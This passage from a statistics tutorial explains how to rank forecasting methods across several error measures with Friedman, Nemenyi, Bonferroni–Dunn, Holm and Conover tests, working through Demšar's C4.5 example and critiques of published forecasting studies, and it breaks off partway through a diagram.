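In *Recurrent Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, Hewamalage, Bergmeir and Bandara (2019) dealt with the choice of error measure by calculating the mean, median and average rank for both sMAPE and MASE over the series in each dataset. They then ranked the models within each dataset by mean sMAPE and separately by mean MASE, because the raw values have very different ranges across datasets. For the three datasets that contain zeros, they used a version of sMAPE whose denominator cannot fall below 0.6. That threshold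 is also a compromise, because 0.6 is negligible for a series in the thousands but large for one that never exceeds 1.

Neupane's results show that the mean error and the average rank can order even the best models differently. For forecasts up to seven days ahead, Chronos-2 has the lowest mean scaled CRPS, at 0.528, compared with 0.531 for an ensemble that averages the forecasts of seven models. The ensemble has the best average rank over the 38 houses, at 3.55, compared with 3.74 for Chronos-2. Both gaps are tiny, so it is sensible to treat the two as tied.

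The ranking can also depend on the forecast horizon. An average over 30 days gives most weight to the later days, when errors are larger. One day ahead, AutoETS, an automatic form of exponential smoothing fitted to each house, beats the tree-based model LightGBM, with errors of 0.763 and 0.792 relative to the weekly naive forecast. Over the whole 30 days, LightGBM is ahead, with 0.808 to AutoETS's 0.824. By scaled CRPS, however, AutoETS is still slightly ahead over 30 days.

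Neupane drew separate critical difference diagrams for day 1, days 1 to 7 and days 1 to 30. Chronos-2 leads the first, the ensemble of seven models leads the second, and an ensemble that also uses weather data leads the third. These changes are weak evidence that the best method depends on the forecast period, because each leader is within about one rank of its closest competitor and the critical difference is 5.90. The longer periods also contain the shorter ones, so the diagrams share some of their forecasts.

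All 48 starting points are Sundays, so the one-day diagram covers only Mondays. Some days are harder to forecast than others in this data. For example, the ensemble has a MASE of 0.81 on Fridays and 0.72 on Tuesdays. A diagram for one horizon is more convincing if the starting points fall on different days of the week.

### Sales forecasts ranked by accuracy, profit and time

*Profit-oriented sales forecasting* ranks 26 models by five measures: MAPE, RMSE, MASE, expected profit and computing time. Twenty of the 35 monthly series are Coca-Cola sales, and the rest are public data. The researchers ranked the models on each of the 840 forecasts and averaged the ranks.

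| Model | MAPE | RMSE | MASE | Profit | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seasonal ARIMA | 10.45 | 10.47 | 10.48 | 10.70 | 18.40 |
| Holt-Winters smoothing | 10.52 | 10.52 | 10.54 | 10.74 | 5.61 |
| Seasonal ARIMA with external data | 10.81 | 10.80 | 10.82 | 11.16 | 20.78 |
| Seasonal decomposition | 11.80 | 11.80 | 11.81 | 12.12 | 9.67 |
| Seasonal random walk | 12.40 | 12.43 | 12.45 | 13.14 | 2.62 |
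| Random walk | 18.43 | 18.41 | 18.42 | 18.11 | 2.52 |

The researchers conclude that the rankings by the three accuracy measures are "virtually the same". They are because the researchers ranked the models on each forecast separately. For a single forecast, RMSE is the absolute error, MAPE is the absolute error divided by the outcome, and MASE is the absolute error divided by the scale. The outcome and the scale are the same for all 26 models, so the three measures must rank them identically. The small differences between the columns, at most 0.12 for any model, probably come from details such as ties and rounding. If the researchers had computed each measure over a series' 24 months and then ranked the models, the measures could have disagreed, and agreement would have been evidence that the ranking doesn't depend much on the choice of measure.

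To calculate expected profit, the researchers multiply the forecast sales volume by the product's profit weight and subtract 1.5% for every percentage point of error, with no penalty for errors of up to 1% in either direction. They explain that this favours a small over-forecast, because a larger volume means a larger expected profit. If the outcome is 100 and the weight is 1, a forecast of 101 scores 101 and a perfect forecast scores 100. A forecast of 110 scores 93.5, while a forecast of 90 scores 76.5.

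An error measure needs a good justification if a perfect forecast does not score best on it. The researchers give a good one, which is that the company considers slight over-forecasting an investment in the future. The profit weights for the public series are random numbers, but they don't affect the ranks because each series has a single positive weight, which cancels in the same way as the MASE scale.

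The top four models are in the same order by profit as by accuracy. Further down, the seasonal random walk falls from 7th by MAPE to 12th by profit. The researchers draw attention to the seasonal decomposition model, which differs significantly from the best model by profit but not by any accuracy measure. This is not evidence that the choice between profit and accuracy matters for this model, because its gap to the best model only grew from 1.35 ranks by MAPE (p = 0.07) to 1.42 by profit (p = 0.03), a small increase that happened to cross the significance threshold.

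The threshold is also doubtful. The researchers describe the 35 series as the blocks of their Friedman test, but they report statistics from 1,059 to 18,708, and the maximum for 35 blocks and 26 methods is 35 × 25 = 875. The tests must have used the 840 forecasts as blocks, which gives a critical difference of about 1.37. With one block per series, it would be about 6.7, far larger than either gap.

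Ranking the models by computing time almost reverses the accuracy ranking. The random walk is the least accurate of the 26 models and the fastest. Holt-Winters has nearly the same accuracy as seasonal ARIMA but takes 0.02 seconds per forecast instead of 3.89, so the researchers recommend it when a company has many series to forecast. They reached this conclusion by comparing the accuracy and time rankings side by side, and averaging the two would have hidden it.

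### Point and probabilistic rankings in larger comparisons

Makridakis and Hibon concluded from the M3 competition that, as in the first M competition, the ranking of the methods depends on the accuracy measure. Besides ranks, the organisers reported sMAPE and "Percentage Better", the share of cases in which a method beats a benchmark such as a random walk. M3 compared only point forecasts. Today's benchmarks often score whole distributions as well, which creates more ways for rankings to differ between measures.

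*fev-bench* ranks 21 models on 100 tasks by both kinds of measure. It reports the average win rate W, the probability that a model beats another randomly chosen model on a randomly chosen task. With M models, the average rank is 1 + (M − 1)(1 − W), so a win rate of 91.4% among 21 models corresponds to an average rank of 2.72. The table below converts some of the win rates to average ranks.

| Model | Average rank by scaled quantile loss | Place | Average rank by MASE | Place |
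|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chronos-2 | 2.72 | 1 | 3.56 | 1 |
| TiRex | 4.34 | 2 | 5.60 | 2 |
| TFT | 10.72 | 9 | 11.86 | 13 |
| CatBoost | 14.12 | 15 | 10.52 | 10 |
| LightGBM | 14.64 | 17 | 11.12 | 11 |
| Seasonal naive | 17.08 | 19 | 17.00 | 19 |

The top eight models, all pretrained, are in the same order by both measures. The main changes are in the middle, where the tree-based models CatBoost and LightGBM do much better on point forecasts than on quantiles, while TFT, a neural network, does worse. XGBoost, also tree-based, showed the same pattern as CatBoost and LightGBM on household electricity, so tree-based models in their usual configurations may often produce good point forecasts but poor intervals.

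With 21 models and 100 rows, the Nemenyi test has a critical difference of about 3.13. TFT is 3.40 ranks ahead of CatBoost on scaled quantile loss, which is significant, but 1.34 ranks behind it on MASE, which is not. Some of the 100 tasks use the same data at different frequencies, so the true threshold is probably higher and TFT's lead on scaled quantile loss less certain than the test suggests. Even so, the two diagrams give quite different impressions of these models.

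### Choosing the measures in advance

Before they see any results, researchers should choose the main measure and how they will average it over series and horizons, and write down both choices. If two equivalent methods are tested at the 5% level under three measures, the probability of a significant difference under at least one of them is between 5% and 15%, depending on how closely the measures agree. A researcher who picks the measure afterwards can report that difference as if it came from a single test.

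The measure should match what the forecasts are for.

| Use of the forecast | Value to take from each method | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Totals and budgets, where errors should cancel out | Mean | RMSE or RMSSE |
| A typical value, with equal costs for high and low errors | Median | MAE or MASE |
| Stock or capacity, where shortages cost nine times as much as surpluses | 0.9 quantile | Quantile loss at 0.9 |
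| Several decisions with different risks | All quantiles | Scaled quantile loss or CRPS |

The ranking is also unfair if only some of the methods are optimized for the chosen measure. Hewamalage and colleagues' guide to forecast evaluation describes papers that compare methods by MAE after training only the new method on absolute error and the competitors on squared error. Some of the new method's advantage then comes from the training objective, which the competitors could have used too. If a method produces a distribution, researchers can take its median for MAE and its mean for RMSE. Neupane, for example, used the median as every model's point forecast.

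Experts disagree about whether to judge one set of point forecasts by several measures. Hewamalage and colleagues cite two views. Stephan Kolassa argues that each measure needs its own point forecast, so scoring one forecast by both MAE and RMSE makes little sense. Koutsandreas and colleagues found that, with large samples, many measures agree on which methods are consistently best, and that training on one measure and testing on another made little difference. Both can be right, because Kolassa's argument matters most for skewed data and closely matched methods, where the choice between mean and median can decide the ranking. One compromise is to choose a main measure that fits the forecasts and use the others as checks.

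### One diagram per measure

Each error measure should have its own diagram, with the same methods and the same rows. Researchers should never stack the measures in one table as extra rows, because this can lower the p-value without adding any information about the methods. For example, the Friedman test gives a p-value of about 0.14 on the table of six datasets and five methods from the Monash archive. Dividing each dataset's MAE values by its average outcome gives a second measure with exactly the same ranks, and adding it as six more rows lowers the p-value to 0.008.

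Adding a third measure that gives the same ranks, such as each method's MAE divided by that of SES, increases the table to 18 rows and lowers the p-value to below 0.001. The critical difference of the Nemenyi test falls from 2.49 to 1.44, and SES becomes significantly worse than Theta, ETS and PR. Measures that rank the methods slightly differently would inflate the significance less, but they would still be computed from the same forecasts of the same six datasets.

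Averaging each method's ranks over the measures before testing avoids the extra rows, but it can give one kind of accuracy more weight than another and hide which kind produced a method's place in the ranking. For example, three measures based on absolute error and one based on quantiles would give point accuracy three quarters of the weight.

Agreement between diagrams is more informative when the measures have different ideal forecasts. When each dataset is a single series, MAE and MASE always rank the methods the same way, so drawing both diagrams adds nothing. RMSE, MAE and CRPS do have different ideal forecasts, so if one method leads significantly in all three diagrams, its lead does not depend on whether users need means, medians or intervals. However, all three diagrams use the same datasets, and if the test period happened to suit the method, it probably did so under every measure.

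When diagrams disagree, the gaps in average rank are more informative than the bars. A bar can join two methods in one diagram but not in another because the gap between them changed by a few hundredths of a rank, as with the seasonal decomposition model. If two methods swap order and the gap is significant in one of the diagrams, the reversal deserves an explanation, and the coverage of the prediction intervals is a good place to look for one. On tasks like those in *fev-bench*, the results support choosing TFT over CatBoost for quantile forecasts. For point forecasts, CatBoost has only a slight edge, which could be due to chance.

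## The Friedman test, the Nemenyi test and the diagram

Once the rows and the error measure are fixed, the remaining steps are arithmetic on ranks. Demšar's table for the C4.5 diagram described earlier is small enough to work through by hand. It has four methods and 14 datasets, with the rank shown in every cell.

The methods are classifiers scored by AUC, which runs from about 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation of two categories. The largest value in each row therefore gets rank 1. With forecast errors, the smallest value would get rank 1, and every later step would be the same. The table below gives the ranks. On the first dataset, for example, plain C4.5 has the lowest AUC, 0.763, and gets rank 4, while the version with both parameters tuned has the highest, 0.798, and gets rank 1.

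| Dataset | Plain C4.5 | m tuned | cf tuned | Both tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (sample) | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Breast cancer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Breast cancer Wisconsin | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Cmc | 4 | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ionosphere | 4 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Iris | 1 | 2.5 | 4 | 2.5 |
| Liver disorders | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Lung cancer | 2.5 | 2.5 | 4 | 1 |
| Lymphography | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Mushroom | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
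| Primary tumor | 4 | 2.5 | 1 | 2.5 |
| Rheum | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Voting | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Wine | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| *Sum of ranks* | 44 | 28 | 40.5 | 27.5 |
| **Average rank** | 3.143 | 2.000 | 2.893 | 1.964 |

The ranks in each row add up to 10, so the four average ranks do too. For k methods the total is k(k + 1)/2, which gives a quick check on any published ranking. The check does not detect a reversed ranking. If software gave rank 1 to the smallest AUC, each average rank R would become 5 − R and the worst method would appear to be the best. The Friedman test would return the same p-value, so its output would not reveal the mistake either.

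In the voting row, two versions have an AUC of 0.975 but ranks 2 and 3, presumably because the unrounded values differ. Ranking Demšar's rounded AUC values gives both versions rank 2.5 and slightly different results, whereas using the printed ranks reproduces his numbers.

### The Friedman statistic

If the four versions were equivalent, each would have an average rank near the middle rank, (k + 1)/2 = 2.5. The Friedman statistic adds up the squared distances of the average ranks Rⱼ from that middle and multiplies the sum by a factor that depends on the number of methods k and the number of rows N:

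χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) × Σ (Rⱼ − (k + 1)/2)²

The distances are 0.643, −0.500, 0.393 and −0.536, and their squares sum to 1.105. The factor is 12 × 14 / 20 = 8.4, so the statistic is 9.28. If the methods are equivalent, the statistic approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 = 3 degrees of freedom. It exceeds the 5% threshold of 7.81 (p = 0.026), so the test rejects the null hypothesis.

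Demšar's rule of thumb is that this approximation needs more than ten datasets and more than five methods. Iman and Davenport showed in 1980 that it is also too conservative, meaning that it rejects too rarely, and proposed a corrected statistic:

F = (N − 1)χ² / (N(k − 1) − χ²) = (13 × 9.28) / (42 − 9.28) = 3.69

The threshold for F with 3 and 39 degrees of freedom is 2.85, and the p-value is about 0.02. *RI-Loss* (2025), which proposes a new training objective for forecasting models, uses the F version of the test.

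The corrected statistic is the F of an ordinary analysis of variance applied to the ranks. Without ties, the squared distances of the ranks from 2.5 add up to 5 in each row, or 70 in the whole table. The differences between the average ranks account for 14 × 1.105 = 15.5 of that, which leaves 54.5. Dividing each part by its degrees of freedom gives 15.5/3 = 5.15 and 54.5/39 = 1.40, so F is 3.69. F is larger when the datasets rank the methods more consistently, because the remainder is smaller.

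The correction makes little difference when results are weak. For the five forecasting methods on six datasets from the Monash archive, the p-value is 0.14 with the chi-squared version and 0.13 with the F version.

### Why software reports a different number

A program given Demšar's printed ranks will often report a Friedman statistic of 10.23 instead of 9.28, and the F computed from it is 4.19 instead of 3.69. Both sets of values are correct, but the larger ones include a correction for ties, which R's standard Friedman function makes automatically and Demšar's formula leaves out.

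Ties reduce the variation in the ranks. In a row with one tied pair in the middle, such as iris, the squared distances from the mean rank sum to 4.5 instead of 5. In the mushroom row, where all four versions tie, they sum to 0. With three tied pairs and one complete tie, the total for the table is 63.5 instead of 70. The correction divides the statistic by 63.5/70, or 0.907, which raises it from 9.28 to 10.23.

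The corrected value is better because the uncorrected formula assumes variation that the tied rows do not have. Both lead to the same conclusion here, but in a table with many ties, such as one with errors rounded to two decimals, they can fall on opposite sides of the threshold. A study should therefore name the software or state whether it corrected for ties. Also re-ranking the voting row as a tie would raise the corrected statistic to 10.95.

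### The critical difference

For the Nemenyi test, the critical difference is:

CD = q × √(k(k + 1) / (6N))

The square root is the standard error of the difference between two average ranks when the methods are equivalent. In one row with four equivalent methods and no ties, two given methods can occupy 12 equally likely pairs of ranks. Their ranks differ by one in six of these pairs, by two in four and by three in two. The average squared difference is therefore (6 × 1 + 4 × 4 + 2 × 9)/12 = 3.33, which equals k(k + 1)/6. Averaging the rank difference over 14 independent rows divides its average square by 14, which gives a standard error of √(3.33/14) = 0.488.

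The multiplier q grows with the number of methods because the largest gap among more pairs tends to be larger by chance. At the 5% level, q is the usual 1.960 for two methods, 2.343 for three, 2.569 for four, 2.728 for five and 3.164 for ten. For Demšar's table, the critical difference at this level is 2.569 × 0.488 = 1.25. At the 10% level, q is 2.291 and the critical difference is 1.12.

A critical difference can be wrong because q was not scaled correctly. The formula above needs the value from the Studentized range distribution divided by √2. *MARS* (2026), which proposes rank statistics that allow for the size of differences, gives the same formula but describes q simply as the Studentized range statistic. Statistical software returns 3.633 for four methods, and using that number without dividing it would give a critical difference of 1.77, which is 41% too large. A quick check is whether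 q for ten methods comes out as 3.164, as in *RI-Loss*.

| Pair | Gap in average rank | 5% level (1.25) | 10% level (1.12) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and both tuned | 1.179 | Not significant | Significant |
| Plain and m tuned | 1.143 | Not significant | Significant |
| cf tuned and both tuned | 0.929 | Not significant | Not significant |
| cf tuned and m tuned | 0.893 | Not significant | Not significant |
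| Plain and cf tuned | 0.250 | Not significant | Not significant |
| m tuned and both tuned | 0.036 | Not significant | Not significant |

Demšar reports both levels to illustrate the procedure. In a real study, moving to 10% because nothing was significant at 5% defeats the purpose of fixing the level beforehand. At 10%, four equivalent methods would show at least one false difference in about one table in ten.

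### When the Friedman test rejects but no pair differs

At the 5% level, the Friedman test finds a significant difference among the four versions, but the Nemenyi test finds none between any two of them. This can happen because the Friedman statistic depends on how far every method's average rank is from the middle rank, while the Nemenyi test can find a significant difference between a pair only if the gap between the best and worst average ranks is large enough.

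Demšar's four versions form two close pairs, with average ranks near 2 and near 3, so all four are well away from the mean of 2.5. For a given gap between best and worst, the Friedman statistic is largest when two methods are at each end. With 14 datasets, the F version of the test then rejects once the gap reaches 0.95. If the other two methods were exactly in the middle, the gap would have to reach 1.34. The Nemenyi threshold is 1.25 in both cases.

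The opposite conflict is therefore possible too. With two methods in the middle and a gap of 1.30, the Nemenyi test would separate the best method from the worst even though the Friedman test does not reject. Researchers usually run the Friedman test first and ignore the pairwise comparisons if it does not reject.

Demšar attributes the first kind of conflict to the post-hoc test's lower power, meaning its lower chance of detecting a real difference. He saw it in only a few of a thousand experiments. When it occurs, the report should state that some of the methods differ but the data do not show which. It should not conclude that the best method differs from the worst. *MARS* also describes the Nemenyi test as conservative, and says that its single threshold often misses differences when there are few datasets. Conover's test, applied to the same ranks, finds differences between some of the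 pairs at the 5% level.

### Comparing every method with one control

Many studies only compare one fixed method, called the control, with each of the others. The control may be a new method, compared with existing ones to see whether it beats them, or a standard method, compared with modified versions to see which changes improve it. With four methods there are three comparisons with the control instead of six pairs, so the threshold for each can be lower at the same family-wise error rate.

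The Bonferroni–Dunn test divides the significance level by the number of comparisons. For three comparisons at 5%, each is tested at 0.05/3, or 1.67%, which gives q = 2.394. The critical difference is 2.394 × 0.488, or 1.168, which Demšar prints as 1.16. With plain C4.5 as the control, tuning both parameters gives a significant improvement, since the gap of 1.179 exceeds the critical difference. Tuning m alone gives a gap of 1.143, which is slightly too small to be significant, and tuning cf alone is far from significant.

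Holm's procedure finds more significant differences than Bonferroni–Dunn in the same three comparisons. It tests them in order of p-value, smallest first, and raises the significance threshold after each rejection. Tuning both parameters has a p-value of 0.016, which is below 0.05/3 = 0.017. Tuning m has a p-value of 0.019, which is below the next threshold of 0.05/2 = 0.025. Tuning cf has a p-value of 0.607 and fails against 0.05. Holm's procedure controls the family-wise error rate as strictly as Bonferroni–Dunn, whose only real advantage is that a single critical difference is easier to explain and draw.

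The lower threshold is valid only if the researchers chose the control before they saw the ranks. If they picked the best method as the control after seeing the results, they have in effect compared all the pairs and need the Nemenyi threshold.

A study that introduces a new method can get a smaller critical difference by using the Bonferroni–Dunn test, which compares only the new method with each of the others. *RAID* (2026) compares a new forecaster with ten others on nine datasets. The Nemenyi critical difference for 11 methods and nine datasets is 5.03, about half the length of an axis that runs from 1 to 11. The Bonferroni–Dunn value, with the new method as the control, would be about 4.39.

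### Drawing the diagram

The diagram takes five steps, shown here for Demšar's table at the 10% level.

1. Sort the methods by average rank: both tuned (1.964), m tuned (2.000), cf tuned (2.893), plain (3.143).
2. Draw an axis from 1 to k and mark each method at its average rank.
3. Draw a segment as long as the critical difference, 1.12, on the same scale above the axis.
4. Start from the best method and find the worst method that is less than one critical difference away. Draw a bar from one to the other. Repeat this from the second-best method, and so on.
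5. Delete every bar that lies entirely inside another, and every bar that covers only one method.

The first bar starts at the version with both parameters tuned. Its limit is 1.964 + 1.118 = 3.082, so it ends at the cf version. The bar from the m version also ends at the cf version, so it lies inside the first and is left out. The bar from the cf version reaches the plain version, so the diagram has two bars.

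```
|---------------------|  CD = 1.12
1                   2                   3                   4
|-------------------|-------------------|-------------------|
                   AB                 C    D
                   ====================
                                      ======
A = both tuned, B = m tuned, C = cf tuned, D = plain C4.5
```

Rank 1 is on the left here, unlike in Demšar's figure. At the 5% level, the segment would be slightly longer and a single bar would join all four versions.

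For comparisons with a control, Demšar replaces the bars with an interval that extends one critical difference on each side of the control's average rank. Every method outside the interval differs significantly from the control. With plain C4.5 as the control, the interval starts at 3.143 − 1.168 = 1.975. The version with both parameters tuned is just outside it, at 1.964, and the version with only m tuned is just inside, at 2.000.

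### Reading the bars

A bar means that the test did not show a difference between the methods it joins, not that they are equally good. At the 5% level, one bar joins the plain version and the version with both parameters tuned, whose average ranks are 1.18 apart. One critical difference either side of that gives a range for the true gap of about zero to 2.4, where the largest possible gap is 3. With two more datasets and the same average ranks, the critical difference would fall to 1.17 and the bar would no longer join them.

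A bar joining methods in the diagram can disappear when more observations are added. *Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) compares ways of putting prediction intervals around forecasts. The test did not separate the top three methods at first, but a clear order emerged among them with more observations. It would have been wrong to conclude from the first diagram that the three were equivalent.

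Bars can overlap, as the two covering the cf version do, because method A may differ significantly from method C even when neither differs significantly from method B.

*RAID* contains a more extreme case. In one of its comparisons, the forecasters have no past values of the series to work from. The average ranks of the 11 methods over nine datasets run from 1.3 to 10.7. With a critical difference of 5.03, the steps above give four bars, listed here with the average ranks at their ends:

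- RAID (1.3) to Moirai (5.9)
- LightGBM (2.2) to DeepAR (6.8)
- TiDE (3.3) to Chronos (7.8)
- Moirai (5.9) to Global Mean (10.7)

Moirai, a pretrained model, is under all four bars. It does not differ significantly from the best method or from the worst, although those two are 9.4 ranks apart. Nine datasets are too few to determine where Moirai belongs in the ranking.

The researchers write that gaps of at least 6.3 ranks separate RAID from the "foundation-model tier". This is true of TimesFM and Chronos, but Moirai is also a foundation model, and its gap is only 4.6, so the Nemenyi test does not separate it from RAID. A planned comparison with RAID as the control would have separated them, because the critical difference for that comparison is 4.39.

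In their other, general comparison, the researchers call the leading methods "statistically tied", a common phrase that suggests more than the test can show. They describe the result more accurately when they add that separating the leaders would take more datasets, or confidence intervals for the individual cells of the table.

Hewamalage and colleagues suggest that users can choose the simplest or fastest of the methods that do not differ significantly from the best. This is reasonable when the critical difference is small, because any difference the test missed is then small too, but it is poor advice when the critical difference is five ranks.

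### Checking the test and the significance level

The bars in two similar-looking diagrams can mean different things. A reader should check the direction of the axis, the test that produced the bars and its significance level, though captions often omit the last two.

*Conformal Prediction Algorithms for Time Series Forecasting* has a diagram with average ranks, thick bars and a critical difference, like Demšar's, but its bars come from Conover's test, which can separate methods at smaller rank gaps than the Nemenyi test. A reader who doesn't know which test was used might conclude that the paper's methods differ more clearly than those in a Nemenyi diagram with the same ranks.

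In *Investigating Compositional Reasoning in Time Series Foundation Models*, Potosnak, Challu and colleagues (2025) compared forecasting models on one artificial and several real datasets, averaging errors over three random seeds. They set the significance level of the Friedman test at 0.2 instead of the usual 0.05. The bars in their diagram come from Wilcoxon tests with Holm's correction, so there is no single critical difference.

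At a level of 0.2, equivalent methods pass the Friedman test one time in five. The five forecasting methods from the Monash archive, with a p-value of 0.14, would pass. A loose first step does limited harm if the tests on the pairs control the family-wise error rate by themselves, as they do with Holm's correction. A strict Friedman test can also block a real difference between two methods because the others rank between them, and a loose one avoids this. But passing at 0.2 is weak evidence that the methods differ at all, and readers who see the diagram will assume the usual 5%.

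### Intervals around the average ranks

Forecasters often show the same result in a plot of multiple comparisons with the best (MCB), which they trace to the tests that Koning and colleagues applied to the M3 competition. Each method has a dot at its average rank and an interval around it, and a shaded band extends the best method's interval across the plot.

Each interval extends half a critical difference to either side of the method's average rank, so two methods' intervals overlap exactly when their average ranks differ by less than the critical difference. Hewamalage and colleagues describe the MCB method as practically equivalent to the Nemenyi test. All the intervals have the same width, so the width does not show how much a method's rank varies from dataset to dataset.

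A common tool for these plots is a function in tsutils, a package for the statistical language R. Kourentzes and Svetunkov, in *Nonparametric multiple comparisons (Nemenyi test)*, compute the critical difference as the undivided Studentized range value times √(k(k + 1)/(12N)). Using 12 instead of 6 under the square root is equivalent to dividing the range value by √2, so the result for Demšar's table is the same, 3.633 × √(20/168) = 1.25.

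The function also returns numerical intervals, which extend a full critical difference on each side and so are twice as wide as the ones in its MCB plot. The table shows both sets of intervals for Demšar's four versions at the 10% level.

| Version | Average rank | Interval in the MCB plot | Interval returned as numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both tuned | 1.964 | 1.41 to 2.52 | 0.85 to 3.08 |
| m tuned | 2.000 | 1.44 to 2.56 | 0.88 to 3.12 |
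| cf tuned | 2.893 | 2.33 to 3.45 | 1.77 to 4.01 |
| Plain C4.5 | 3.143 | 2.58 to 3.70 | 2.02 to 4.26 |

In the plot, the plain version's interval starts at 2.58, just beyond the ends of the two best methods' intervals, so it differs from both. The returned intervals all overlap, so applying the overlap rule to them would lead to the wrong conclusion that no methods differ. With these intervals, two methods differ if one's average rank lies outside the other's interval. The plain version's average rank of 3.143 lies outside the interval from 0.85 to 3.08, so the conclusion is the same as in the plot.

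The shaded band can make readers see a significant difference where the test finds none. Yang, Athanasopoulos and colleagues (2024) write in the captions of *Forecast Linear Augmented Projection (FLAP)* that methods outside the shaded region are significantly worse than the best. This is correct only if a method's whole interval is outside. The cf version's dot, at 2.893, is outside the best method's band, which ends at 2.52, but its interval starts at 2.33, so the test finds no significant difference between the two.

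FLAP improves forecasts of many series by also forecasting weighted sums of them, called components. On visitor numbers for 77 Australian regions, the MCB plots separate the best FLAP versions from the unadjusted forecasts at all three horizons shown, but do not separate the two best versions, which use 77 and 200 components. The average error also barely improves beyond about 150 components, so the smaller version is a sensible choice, with better support than the plots alone would give.

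The line plot in tsutils needs even more care. It resembles a critical difference diagram, but one line can cover methods that differ significantly, which Demšar's rule never allows. Kourentzes and Svetunkov draw each method's line from the best to the worst of all the methods within one critical difference of it, in both directions, so the two ends can be almost two critical differences apart. For Demšar's table at the 10% level, the code produces three lines, and the one for the cf version covers all four methods, including the plain version and the two that are significantly better than it.

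The function colours the intervals and lines grey if the Friedman test does not reject, which is a useful warning. It also drops every row with a missing value before ranking, which changes the order of the methods for some datasets, as in the hypothetical case where ARIMA fails on CIF 2016. According to the manual by Kourentzes and Svetunkov, rows can be different series or different forecast origins, so the user has to decide whether they are independent.

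Open Forecasting's blog post *Accuracy of forecasting methods* uses artificial errors of four methods on 100 series to compare the tsutils function with one that fits a regression to the ranks and takes its threshold from Student's t distribution. With tsutils, method 2 is significantly worse than methods 1 and 3 but not method 4. The regression gives narrower intervals, so method 2 is significantly worse than all three. Both functions draw an MCB plot, so readers can't tell from the plot's name which test was used.

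The post also explains the average ranks as a comparison of the methods' median errors. The two orders agree in its example, but they can differ. Suppose method A has errors of 1, 5 and 9 on three series and method B has 2, 4 and 10. B has the lower median, 4 against 5, but A has the lower error on two of the three series and therefore the better average rank. An MCB plot of ranks shows which methods tend to do better on the same series, and comparing medians requires a separate calculation.

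*Identifying Key Influencers using an Egocentric Network-based Randomized Design* (2025) describes an older procedure, also called MCB, that Jason Hsu introduced in 1984. It compares each method only with the best of the others and returns the set of methods that could be the true best. It makes one comparison per method instead of one per pair, and each is one-sided, so the threshold is lower.

At the 5% level, a threshold of this kind would be about 1.0 for Demšar's average ranks, instead of 1.25. Plain C4.5, which is 1.18 behind the leader, would then drop out of the set of possible winners, whereas in the forecasters' plot at 5% its interval still overlaps the shaded band. The forecasters' version therefore uses a stricter test than necessary for researchers who only want to know which methods could be the best, but it also covers comparisons between any two methods further down the ranking.

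## Conover's post-hoc test

Conover's test finds up to four significant pairs among the versions of C4.5, where the Nemenyi test found no significant differences at the 5% level. Conover's test estimates chance variation from the observed ranks, while the Nemenyi test calculates it by assuming that all methods are equivalent. The basic form of Conover's test also does not correct for the number of pairs compared.

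"Conover's test" can refer to either of two post-hoc tests in *On Multiple-Comparisons Procedures* (Conover and Iman, 1979). One follows the Friedman test, and the other follows the Kruskal–Wallis test, which compares independent groups by ranking all observations together. Methods that forecast the same datasets need the Friedman version, which ranks the methods within each dataset, or block. The Python package scikit-posthocs has similarly named functions for the two tests: `posthoc_conover_friedman` for blocks and `posthoc_conover` for independent groups (Terpilowski, 2026, *scikit-posthocs Documentation*).

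Ranking all the errors in a table together can hide almost all the evidence of differences between methods. In the small table from the Monash archive, the ranges of errors on the six datasets don't overlap. For example, every error on Carparts is smaller than every error on NN5 Daily. If a researcher ranks all 30 errors together, the rank of an error therefore depends mostly on its dataset. The Kruskal–Wallis test, which ranks them this way, gives a p-value of 0.99, compared with 0.14 for the Friedman test, which ranks errors within each dataset.

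### The rule and a worked example

After a significant Friedman test, Conover's rule is that two methods differ if their rank sums Rᵢ and Rⱼ satisfy

|Rᵢ − Rⱼ| > t × √[2(N·A − ΣR²) / ((N − 1)(k − 1))]

A is the sum of the squared ranks in the table, and ΣR² is the sum of the k squared rank sums. The multiplier t is the two-sided 5% critical value of Student's t distribution with (N − 1)(k − 1) degrees of freedom. Dividing both sides by N turns the threshold into a critical difference for average ranks.

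For Demšar's 14 datasets and four versions, the calculation goes as follows.

1. A row without ties contributes 1 + 4 + 9 + 16 = 30 to A. The three rows with one tied pair contribute 29.5 each and the mushroom row contributes 25, so A = 413.5.
2. The rank sums are 44, 28, 40.5 and 27.5, and their squares add up to 5,116.5.
3. N·A − ΣR² = 14 × 413.5 − 5,116.5 = 672.5.
4. The standard error of a difference between rank sums is √(2 × 672.5/39) = 5.87.
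5. With 39 degrees of freedom, t is 2.02, so the threshold is 11.88 in rank sums, or 0.85 in average ranks.

The formula comes from the same analysis of variance on the ranks as the corrected Friedman statistic. With ties taken into account, removing the differences between the four versions leaves a variation of 63.5 − 15.5 = 48.0. Dividing this by 39 degrees of freedom gives a variance of 1.23 for a single rank. The difference between two average ranks over 14 rows has a variance of 2 × 1.23/14 = 0.176, so its standard error is 0.419. Multiplying this by 2.02 gives 0.85 again.

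Checking a formula copied from the web against an example like this one can catch errors. StatsDirect's help page *Friedman and Cochran Q Tests* shows the expression under the root as 2N(A − ΣR²), with N multiplying both terms. This is negative for the page's own example. The R code further down the page has the correct formula.

### Three diagrams from one table

| Pair | Gap in average rank | Conover p-value | Threshold in Holm's procedure | Conover, uncorrected | Conover with Holm | Nemenyi |
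|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain and both tuned | 1.179 | 0.0077 | 0.0083 | Differ | Differ | – |
| Plain and m tuned | 1.143 | 0.0096 | 0.0100 | Differ | Differ | – |
| cf tuned and both tuned | 0.929 | 0.033 | 0.0125 | Differ | – | – |
| cf tuned and m tuned | 0.893 | 0.040 | Not reached | Differ | – | – |
| Plain and cf tuned | 0.250 | 0.55 | Not reached | – | – | – |
| m tuned and both tuned | 0.036 | 0.93 | Not reached | – | – | – |

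Holm's procedure now covers six pairs instead of three comparisons with a control, so its first threshold is 0.05/6. It rejects the null hypothesis for two pairs, both by small margins, and stops at the third. The three sets of bars are shown below on one axis.

```
1                   2                   3                   4
|-------------------|-------------------|-------------------|
                   AB                 C    D

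Conover, uncorrected (CD = 0.85)
                   ==                 ======

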